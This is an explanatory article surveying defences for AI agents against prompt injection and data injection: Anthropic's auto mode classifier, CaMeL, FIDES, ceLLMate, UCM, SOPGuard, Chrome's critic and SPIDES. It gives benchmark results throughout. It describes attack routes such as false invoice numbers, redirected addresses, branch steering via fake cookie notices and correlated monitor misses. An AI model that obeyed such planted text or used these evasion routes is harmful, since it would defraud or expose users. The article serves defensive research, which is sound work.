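The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. WebAgentGuard is designed to pause the agent and let the user decide whether to go on. Users who almost never saw a real attack would soon learn to click "continue". BrowseSafe withholds the page, so a false alarm can deprive the agent of content it needs. A filter can also pass the page on with a warning. False alarms then do little harm, but the decision is left to the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

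The average rate also understates the danger to someone an attacker has targeted. A person who receives a hostile email every morning has a much higher *p* than one in 100,000, and an alarm in that inbox deserves more attention.

### Checks on what the agent does

A safeguard can also check the action that the agent proposes. The obvious way is to ask the user to approve it, but people are bad at reviewing actions when there are many to approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who did was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

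Auto mode replaces most of those requests with an automatic check. Anthropic built it for Claude Code and announced in October 2026 that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the two-layer design.

The input layer is a probe that scans whatever the agent's tools return, including web pages. If any content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning telling the agent to distrust that content and keep to the user's request.

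The output layer is a classifier that judges the agent's actions before they happen, except for low-risk ones such as reading a file. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes web pages and files because they are where an attacker's text would be, and removes the agent's own explanations because a hijacked or overeager agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

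The classifier works in two stages to limit false alarms. A fast stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a slower stage reviews the same material and reasons about it. In Anthropic's tests on Claude Code, the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of data thefts missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. A blocked agent is told why and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

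The same design would suit the email attack from November 2025. The user asked only for draft replies, so a classifier can flag the forwarding of the confidential emails without reading the vendor's message.

Anthropic acknowledges that withholding the page from the classifier prevents it from checking where a detail in an action came from. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to pay the latest invoice, and a false invoice supplies the attacker's account number. The payment matches the request, and the invoice may contain no instruction for the probe to detect. This is data injection, in which false or chosen data leads the agent to take a harmful action without instructing it to do so.

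### Whether the layers fail together

Anthropic argues that the probe and the classifier protect the agent better together than either does alone, because an attack has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that the classifier accepts. Combining them helps less if they tend to miss the same attacks.

Take 1,000 attacks and two layers, a filter and an action check, each of which misses 10% when tested alone. These numbers are invented. The filter lets 100 attacks through. If the check's failures are unrelated to the filter's, it misses 10% of those 100, and 10 attacks succeed. That is 1% of the original 1,000, the product of the two miss rates. But suppose that 60 of the 100 attacks that the check misses are also among the 100 that the filter missed. Then 60 attacks succeed, or 6%. If the layers miss exactly the same attacks, 100 succeed and the check adds nothing.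 In all these cases each layer has a miss rate of 10%. In general,

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses, given that the filter missed),

and separate tests of the two layers do not reveal the last term. It can also be lower than the check's overall miss rate, if the check happens to be good at catching what the filter lets through.

The two layers are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Developers may train both on similar examples, which leaves both weak against the same unfamiliar attacks. An adaptive attacker can also keep changing an attack until it gets past both layers. Keeping the page away from the classifier removes one important cause of overlap, because the same text can no longer fool both layers directly. But a hijacked agent still writes the actions that the classifier judges, and Anthropic concedes that an injection that takes over the agent may also get past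 the classifier.

Testing the whole system requires no assumption about independence. Anthropic did this for Claude for Chrome in November 2025, with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with no safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. The original safeguards therefore stopped about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five. This comparison is rough because an adaptive attacker may use different attacks against each version. The other three models in the test showed the same pattern. Anthropic said that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

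### Raising the attacker's cost

Every layer makes a learned judgement about text, images or actions, and some input may defeat it. Shi and colleagues note that formal guarantees about worst-case behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings. Further training changes which inputs cause errors and makes errors rarer. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier against attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode.

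The makers don't dispute this. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved, and says it aims to keep making attacks harder. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that, in AI security generally, a defence can be worth having if it makes an attack much harder, even if the attack remains possible.

This argument is a good one for the attackers that scans of the live web have found so far. Most of them reuse a few templates and hope that some agent obeys. If a template stops working on the popular browsers, many of these attackers will lack the skill or motive to develop another. Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks that can be built once and used on many people, and a defence that forces the attacker to tailor each attempt removes much of the advantage of reuse.

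The argument is weaker when a single successful attack is worth a lot, such as one that gives access to a company's email or a large bank account. Searching for attacks may also become cheaper. GPT-Red found attacks in far more scenarios than human contestants did. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to it, but other groups can train their own attack models. Defenders benefit from the same automation, so it is hard to say which side gains more.

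OpenAI and Anthropic still advise precautions in case these defenses fail. OpenAI recommends running Atlas's agent logged out when a task doesn't need the user's accounts, and Anthropic tells developers to review high-stakes changes themselves.

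## How can an agent be built so that data cannot give it orders?

When an agent relies on filters and training to resist attacks, the model that chooses its actions still reads the hostile page, so security depends on how rarely that model follows the attacker's instructions. The alternative is to divide the work so that the model choosing the actions doesn't read the page. Later versions add rules, enforced by ordinary software, about where data may go. Such a design can block whole classes of attack however the attacker words them, but it completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, and someone has to decide which data it may trust.

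### Two models and sealed variables

Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides what to do. It can use tools such as search or email, but it never receives text from outside. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that carries out the privileged model's actions and passes values between the two models. It stores anything from outside in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.

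Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The work could go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the notes. The controller fetches them, stores them as NOTES and reports back only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model which document Bob wanted, according to NOTES. The controller stores the answer as TITLE.
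3. The privileged model asks for Bob's address in the same way, and the controller stores it as ADDRESS.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the document called TITLE, which becomes FILE.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to email FILE to ADDRESS. The controller fills in the real values and sends the message.

Suppose someone plants an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files. The privileged model never reads it. The quarantined model might obey it, but it can only return text, which the controller seals in a variable. None of the five steps deletes anything, so the files are safe.

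The address still comes from the notes, so planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the controller would email the file there. Planted text could also change the document's name, which would let the attacker choose the file. Neither attack would change the plan the user's request called for. Data injection, such as a false address listed as Bob's, would work just as well.

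Willison missed this flaw in 2023, but called the proposal "pretty bad" for other reasons. He thought it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and that a single programming mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Google DeepMind pointed out the flaw in 2025, in the paper that introduced CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues). The example of Bob's document comes from that paper. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system deals with it. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look roughly like this:

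```
notes = get_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
file = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values were derived from which others. It also tags each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Other people can edit the notes, so the notes and the address taken from them are untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy for sending email might allow any recipient the user already trusts and require the user's approval for anyone else. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address with an unfamiliar one, the program stops at the last line and asks the user to approve it.

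The fixed program and the policies protect against different things. The program is written from trusted information alone, and the agent's actions stay within it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "control-flow integrity". Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. The policies cover the values that move through the program, such as Bob's address. CaMeL can run without any policies, but then an attacker can still redirect the file.

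*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows roughly how much protection the fixed program gives by itself. The paper sorts the 144 pairings of a user task with an attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, the simulated environment that CAISI also used. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user wanted a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance generally defeats these attacks. In the other 47, the plan could already contain what the attacker needs, so fixing it in advance is not enough.

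### FIDES: labels and two rules

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. The technique labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, and blocks actions that the labels forbid.

In FIDES, each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the system combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, then only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both:

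{Ann, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}.

The model's conversation has labels too. Once the model has read untrusted text, the system treats everything it proposes afterwards as untrusted, because there is no precise way to tell which parts of the input affected the output. Before an action goes ahead, code outside the model can check two rules:

- **Untrusted data may not influence consequential actions.** For an action such as a payment, both the decision to act and the details must come from trusted data.
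- **Private data may reach only permitted readers.** If R is the set of people who would receive the data and S is the set allowed to read it, then every member of R must be in S (R ⊆ S).

Sending the document to the false address for Bob breaks the first rule because the address came from untrusted notes. If the document is private, sending it there also breaks the second rule because the attacker is not a permitted reader. The second rule wouldn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it would limit what the injection could leak. The first rule alone would let the agent send private data to an outsider if the user's own request called for it.

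Neither rule depends on whether a text looks like an attack, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker. An attack can succeed only if a label is wrong or the rules permit the action the attacker wants.

An ordinary agent with these rules would not be very useful, because it could no longer take consequential actions after reading one email. FIDES therefore borrows Willison's use of variables to hide any value that would make the conversation's labels more restrictive if the planning model saw it. The planning model can still pass the hidden value to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it.

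FIDES also doesn't commit to a complete plan in advance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES's planning model can open a variable and read the contents. The conversation then takes on the label of what the model read, which restricts what the agent may do for the rest of the task.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran a static test with one of AgentDojo's strongest ready-made attacks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with the rules switched off, and none with the rules on. These counts exclude successes that the researchers checked by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's automatic scoring gave 160, 23 and 3.

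No attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with the rules either. The variables are there mainly to recover some of the usefulness that the rules take away, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

| Agent | Model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
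| FIDES with rules | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary agent | o1 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| FIDES with rules | o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used the variables better than GPT-4o, but FIDES still failed to complete many banking and Slack tasks. Both models are now old. When Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES on GPT-5, it completed 57.1% of all tasks without human approval.

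The rules in these tests were weaker than the two rules stated above. For the first rule, Costa and colleagues checked whether the decision to act was trusted, but ignored the labels on the action's details. FIDES could therefore still email the document to a false address for Bob, because the decision to send it came from the user. The researchers could have also required the address to be trusted, but then even a correct address in the notes would have needed approval. None of the benchmark's attacks got through this gap, so the zero successful attacks do not show that the gap is closed.

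CaMeL also keeps successful attacks at or near zero. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists its published results with GPT-4o, in which no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.6% of tasks in normal conditions and 54.5% under attack. In the paper's own tests, an undefended agent completed 83.0% of tasks in normal conditions but 50.0% under attack, and 57.7% of the attacks succeeded. So the loss in completed tasks from using CaMeL comes mostly on days when nobody attacks, which for most users will be nearly every day.

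Other teams have completed fewer tasks with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. *CapLite* (2026), which covers 15 models, reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, or about 0.14%. Both papers present competing defences, and because CaMeL depends on a model writing correct programs, it will do worse with a weaker model or an awkward adaptation.

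*MetaPermit* (2026) raises a more basic problem with the low attack rates. In its runs, CaMeL often blocked the attack but failed the user's task. One model had 5,581 such cases, and in 4,706 of them the agent made no more than two tool calls before stopping. An agent that stops early will avoid many attacks, but that has little to do with CaMeL's guarantee.

An agent can also reach zero successful attacks on AgentDojo without a security guarantee. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did so by having another language model clean up whatever the tools returned, and their agent still completed 74.1% of tasks in normal conditions. They attribute the result to weak attacks in the benchmark. A better reason than a zero on AgentDojo to prefer CaMeL or FIDES is that their rules should also hold against attacks the benchmark doesn't contain.

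Both designs make an agent more expensive to run. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that FIDES with GPT-4o costs an average of 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, depending on the setting, which is 1.6 to 4.3 times the cost of an agent with the same rules but no variables. These amounts are small, and the researchers had not tried to reduce them. The extra steps also take time. A travel task needed an average of 7.7 turns with FIDES, compared with 4.5 without the variables.

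### When the next step depends on the content

The lost tasks tend to be those in which the agent's next action depends on the content of the data. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much information about the data the planning model needs. It can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. It can also send a summary of them by having the quarantined model write the summary and passing that on unread. But if the user wants a calendar entry only if one of the emails contains a meeting request, the agent's next action depends on the content. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are of this last kind, compared with 10% in travel and 5% in office work.

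CaMeL can handle the meeting request with an "if" in the program, since both outcomes are predictable. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, then show the answer to the planning model. A policy may then allow a consequential action, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

An attacker may still be able to choose the quarantined model's answer. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a hotel room booked if the hotel's rating is above 4. An attacker who can get the model to answer "yes" can get the room booked whatever the hotel's rating.

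A request to do everything on a to-do list is harder, because the list determines which actions the agent should take. If other people can add to the list, the user has asked the agent to take orders from them. CaMeL can't plan for items it hasn't seen. FIDES has to read the list, and its rules then forbid the consequential actions the items call for.

Garby and colleagues found an odd example of this when they ran CaMeL without policies. A user task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and the attacks succeeded. The program was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but the file's contents still determined what the agent did.

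In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL with its policies on blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs of the user tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. They also built their own agent, Randori, which can declare certain untrusted data trustworthy, but only while writing its plan, before it has seen the data. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions for paying a bill, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request.

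The rules can't distinguish those two attacks from honest use, because a real bill and a fake one in the same file have the same source and label. The system can trust the file and sometimes pay a fraudster, or distrust it and leave every bill to the user.

### Who writes the rules, and who approves the exceptions

The agent needs a source for its labels and policies. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clean comparison, but outside a benchmark nobody has a list of the places where attacks will appear. In practice, a system could infer some labels, for instance by assuming that only an email's sender and recipients may read it.

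Each consequential tool also needs a policy. Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools. A company with hundreds of tools would have many more assignments to maintain, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists "policy sprawl" among CaMeL's practical limits. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

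When an action breaks a rule, the agent can ask the user to approve it. That sounds like a pure cost, but Kolluri and colleagues point out that many agents already ask before consequential actions. Rules can remove some of those requests, because an action that clearly satisfies them needs no approval on security grounds. The researchers also built an improved version of FIDES, called Prudentia, which informs the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo with GPT-5, they found:

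| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The totals count approvals only on tasks the agent completed, averaged over repeated runs. By this measure, rules make an agent interrupt the user less, if the alternative is an agent that asks about everything. The gain also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks than FIDES without approvals, and it cost two to three times as much to run.

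Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question rather than ten. But a wrong answer can do more harm, because vouching for a hostile email makes every instruction in it trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user will review each request and reject the harmful ones. Most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study failed to do that. Users may pay more attention when there are fewer requests, but the guarantee of any design that relies on approval still depends on their judgement.

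### What the guarantees leave out

The rules govern actions and the movement of private data, but some attacks involve neither. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text makes the agent tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth visiting. Costa and colleagues exclude such attacks from their count because the agent takes no wrong action and leaks nothing. An email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES would label the resulting text untrusted, and the agent could show the user the label or withhold the text.

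This exclusion is large for a browser agent, because people often want one to tell them about pages they haven't read. A false summary can lead the user to buy the wrong product or, as in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's example, to call a false phone number for their bank. The user then carries out the harmful action, so no check on the agent's actions will catch it.

CaMeL's creators also exclude some attacks from the threats it is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues report two successful injections in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, which the creators exclude, the agent followed a hostile document's instruction to pay a bill. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

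Private information can also leak indirectly. If an agent's actions depend on a bank balance, someone who sees those actions can learn something about the balance. Costa and colleagues chose not to block this in FIDES because blocking it would rule out too many useful actions. Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Randori runs on an interpreter whose security properties Garby and colleagues have proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, while CaMeL has no comparable proof.

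Even correct tracking protects only the part of a system it covers. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents, one of which assigned work to the others. This agent treated text from a database as untrusted but included a summary of it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so a planted instruction in the summary could change the second agent's plan.

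On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents also sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The 0.2% rate is small, but it comes from a design flaw that an attacker could target.

CaMeL and FIDES also depend on tools that return data with usable labels and that each do one known thing, such as sending an email. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, point out that a web browser meets neither condition, because a shop's own text and a stranger's review can share a page and an origin, and the same click tool might follow a link or delete an account.

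## Can that separation be enforced on ordinary web pages?

CaMeL and FIDES can apply a rule about email because their "send email" tool only sends email. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and what a click does depends on the page. Labeling a page's content is also hard, because usually only the site's operator knows which parts came from strangers and which are private.

Researchers have tried moving the check to places where it has more information, such as the browser's outgoing requests or the page before the model sees it. Google has built some of the same ideas into Chrome. The most complete attempt so far is SPIDES, from October 2026. No attack succeeded in its test, and SPIDES argues that this follows from the design and doesn't depend on which attacks it tested.

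### Checking requests instead of clicks

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) first barred an agent from navigating directly to a certain site, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. There are too many routes to the same page for a list of forbidden clicks to cover them all.

Their system, ceLLMate, therefore checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a site's server. A click that changes something on the site normally ends in such a request, and requests have stable meanings. For example, on GitLab, a code-management site, a request to one particular address always adds a login key to the account. The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that gives these requests names such as "view cart" and "place order", and someone the user trusts writes policies about the named actions. When the user sets a task, a language model that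 sees only the task and the policies picks the smallest set of policies the task needs. The user confirms that set once, and a browser extension blocks any request it doesn't allow.

Policies can have conditions. If the user wants to spend at most $50, the extension can compare the total at checkout with the limit. It can also count purchases, since an agent could otherwise buy two $49 baskets, each of which would pass the check.

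To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts, each attempting one attacker's goal on GitLab, such as deleting a project, under policies that allowed only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12, as any working version would have, because every goal needed an action that the policies forbade.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment could post private data in a comment, and ceLLMate does not track whether hostile text led it to do so. ceLLMate also depends on complete sitemaps, and where a sitemap has gaps, the user must again rely on the model. The team built the GitLab sitemap, which has 51 entries, by hand.

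### Writing the whole plan first

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL's fixed plan to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model writes the entire program before it has seen anything on the screen. A quarantined model then looks at screenshots and supplies the information the program needs, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is showing.

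The program has to anticipate everything that might appear. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average 52 lines and about four branches. For computer use, they average 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that don't run.

The design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure is generous because it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the planning version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first, which is the more relevant result for someone who runs a task only once.

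Planted text can't add an action to a finished plan, but it can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Nearly every plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click through to an attacker's site. CaMeL would normally rely on policies here, but the researchers left them out because "click" gives a policy no information on which to base a decision.

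One substitute, comparing the screenshot with the page's code, stopped the false notice in some kinds of advertisement but missed it in others. Another, having a second model check the first model's answers, also failed, even with settings so strict that they caused many false alarms.

### Guarding the border between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPGuard, which extends the browser's same-origin policy to the agent. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent is about to write text from one origin into a page on another, SOPGuard stops it, names both origins and asks the user whether to continue.

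The main difficulty is tracing where a text came from after the agent has summarised or combined its sources. Labelling every text with every site visited so far would be safe, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because needless confirmations would frustrate users. SOPGuard instead asks the agent's own model which earlier material it used. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the resulting labels agreed closely with those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1, but the separation still depends on the model's judgement. FIDES avoids relying on that judgement by treating everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

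Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent. On a benchmark they had built themselves, attacks made the unprotected agent carry private data to another site in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, the sites and the kind of attack. SOPGuard reduced the rate to 0.00, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer.

The reported zero would not include any paraphrased leaks, because a run counted as a leak only if the text the agent wrote exactly matched the data the attacker wanted. The result also depends on the user refusing each harmful transfer. SOPGuard doesn't check what happens within a single origin, so it would not stop an attack that stays inside the user's webmail, as Anthropic's email example can.

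Wang and colleagues also tested filters as an alternative, including WARD, which another team had developed. WARD missed at most 2% of hostile pages but flagged 26% to 47% of clean ones. In its developers' own test, it flagged about 1.3% of clean pages.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

The operators of some sites can tell the agent's software which parts of a page to distrust. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called UCM, in which the site's operator marks content it can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. UCM replaces each marked part with a numbered placeholder before the agent sees the page. The agent can still see the layout, the buttons and the operator's own text.

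If the agent needs something from a hidden review, it asks a quarantined model. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a short list, so an instruction can't get through. On ten purpose-built sites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter on the page. On a working copy of GitLab, some tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's name, which the user had to approve before the agent could finish.

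The team then strengthened the attacks from an existing benchmark and ran them on GitLab. The attacks succeeded in 17% of runs against an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4, and in none of the runs with UCM.

An attacker can still try to make the quarantined model give a false answer. Suppose the user wants to invite a colleague to a project, and the agent has to find that project in a list of hidden names. If the quarantined model answers "yes" when asked whether a planted project is the right one, the colleague gets access to the wrong project. This attack is harder than planting an instruction and hoping that some agent follows it, because the attacker would have to anticipate the task. Nikolić and colleagues suggest adding policies or user confirmation for sensitive actions.

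### What Google built into Chrome

In December 2025, Google described its protections for agents in Chrome, which combine fixed rules with models. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vets the agent's actions without seeing untrusted content. Google Cloud says it was partly inspired by CaMeL and sees only metadata about each proposed action. If the critic vetoes an action, the agent has to find another way or return control to the user, according to CyberInsider's *Google Launches New Security Architecture for AI Agents in Chrome*.

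Chrome also limits the agent to origins relevant to the task. The agent can read all of these origins but act on only some of them. Certain actions also need the user's approval. AiNews' *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features with Human Oversight Guardrails* gives purchases and access to banking and medical sites as examples.

The critic is much like the action classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, and it also has difficulty spotting data injection. Because the critic is itself a model, its judgements about what to veto can be wrong.

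The limits on origins are closer to a fixed rule, though Meng and colleagues find them coarse. To buy something from a shop, the agent needs permission to act there, and that permission also covers actions the task doesn't need. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. As Nikolić and colleagues understand the design, the agent doesn't see frames that come from unrelated origins. But in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, Chrome with Gemini read a framed page from another origin. Perhaps Chrome counted the frame as relevant because it was on the page the user had asked about.

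### SPIDES on a shop page

SPIDES, whose team includes creators of both FIDES and UCM, hides content as UCM does. It also tracks what the agent has seen and applies FIDES's two rules: untrusted content must not influence consequential actions, and private data must not be sent to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

In SPIDES, the user lists the origins whose operators they trust. Those operators label parts of their pages to show whether they vouch for the content and who may read it. SPIDES ignores labels from any other origin and treats everything there as untrusted and public.

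Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page that shows a pair of earphones, the latest review and the user's saved card:

| Part of the page | Does the shop vouch for it? | Who may read it? | What the agent first sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Yes | Anyone | The text |
| Latest review | No | Anyone | A placeholder |
| Saved card | Yes | The user and the shop | A placeholder |

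The agent's conversation has labels too. It starts as trusted, and anyone may read it. SPIDES hides any part of the page that would make those labels stricter. The review would make the conversation untrusted. The card would reduce its permitted readers from everyone to two parties:

everyone ∩ {user, shop} = {user, shop}.

Suppose the user wants the earphones, and the agent needs to check which card is on file. It asks SPIDES to reveal the card, and the last four digits appear. From then on, only the user and the shop may read the conversation, but the conversation is still trusted and the review is still hidden.

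The agent then proposes a click on "Buy". SPIDES can't predict what a click will do and doesn't try to work out whether the user is logged in, so it treats every click on a trusted site as potentially consequential. It checks whether anything untrusted has entered the conversation or the details of the click. Nothing has, so SPIDES lets the purchase go ahead without asking the user.

The outcome changes if the user wants the earphones only when the latest review is good. A quarantined model can read the review, but SPIDES hides that model's answer from the agent too. The agent has to reveal the answer to act on it, which makes the conversation untrusted for the rest of the task, so clicking "Buy" now needs the user's approval. UCM would have let the agent see a "yes" and continue.

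The checks for other actions depend on the target. In the table, "trusted influence" means nothing untrusted has entered the conversation or the details of the action. "Permitted reader" means the receiving site is allowed to read all the data involved.

| Action | On a trusted site | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the page | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Filling in a field without submitting it | Trusted influence or permitted reader | Trusted influence or permitted reader |
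| Clicking, submitting or navigating | Trusted influence | Trusted influence or permitted reader |
| Running its own code | Blocked | Blocked |

The "or" means that an agent that has seen nothing untrusted may type the card details into any site. The reasoning is that if no attacker has influenced the agent, no attacker caused the transfer. The rules therefore offer little protection against a model that leaks data by mistake.

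### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet because no existing benchmark had both legitimate tasks that cross between sites and attacks within and across sites. It is a closed imitation of the web with 28 sites and 470 pages. It has 56 user tasks, 22 of which move information between sites, and 56 attack scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent take an unauthorised action, and in the other half, to obtain private data. The attacker might run a whole site, post on a legitimate one or control a frame inside it.

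The test gave attackers a large advantage. In 50 scenarios, the planted text was an instruction. If it reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's response with actions chosen by the attacker, so the model's training could not help. The other six scenarios used data injection, which plants false values instead of instructions. Because a model's reaction to a false value couldn't be predicted, the test used the models' own responses in those scenarios.

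The team ran everything five times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The attack success rates below are shares of scenario runs, and the ranges cover the five models. Some totals combine the paper's separate figures for each type of attack or task.

| Defence | All attacks | Planted instructions | Data injection | Tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
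|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57–96% | 58–98% | 40–80% | 58–91% | None |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 55–77% | 30–50% | 58–93% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 0% | 43–63% | 43–68% | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

The first row shows how much damage an attack can do when the model does not resist. It does not estimate how often these models fall for real attacks, because the test made them obey most of the time.

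SOPGuard did badly because many of the attacks stayed within a single site. In one scenario, a message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard raised no alarm, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SOPGuard also interrupted legitimate tasks. When the agent had to look up a product from a deals site on a shopping search engine, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in four.

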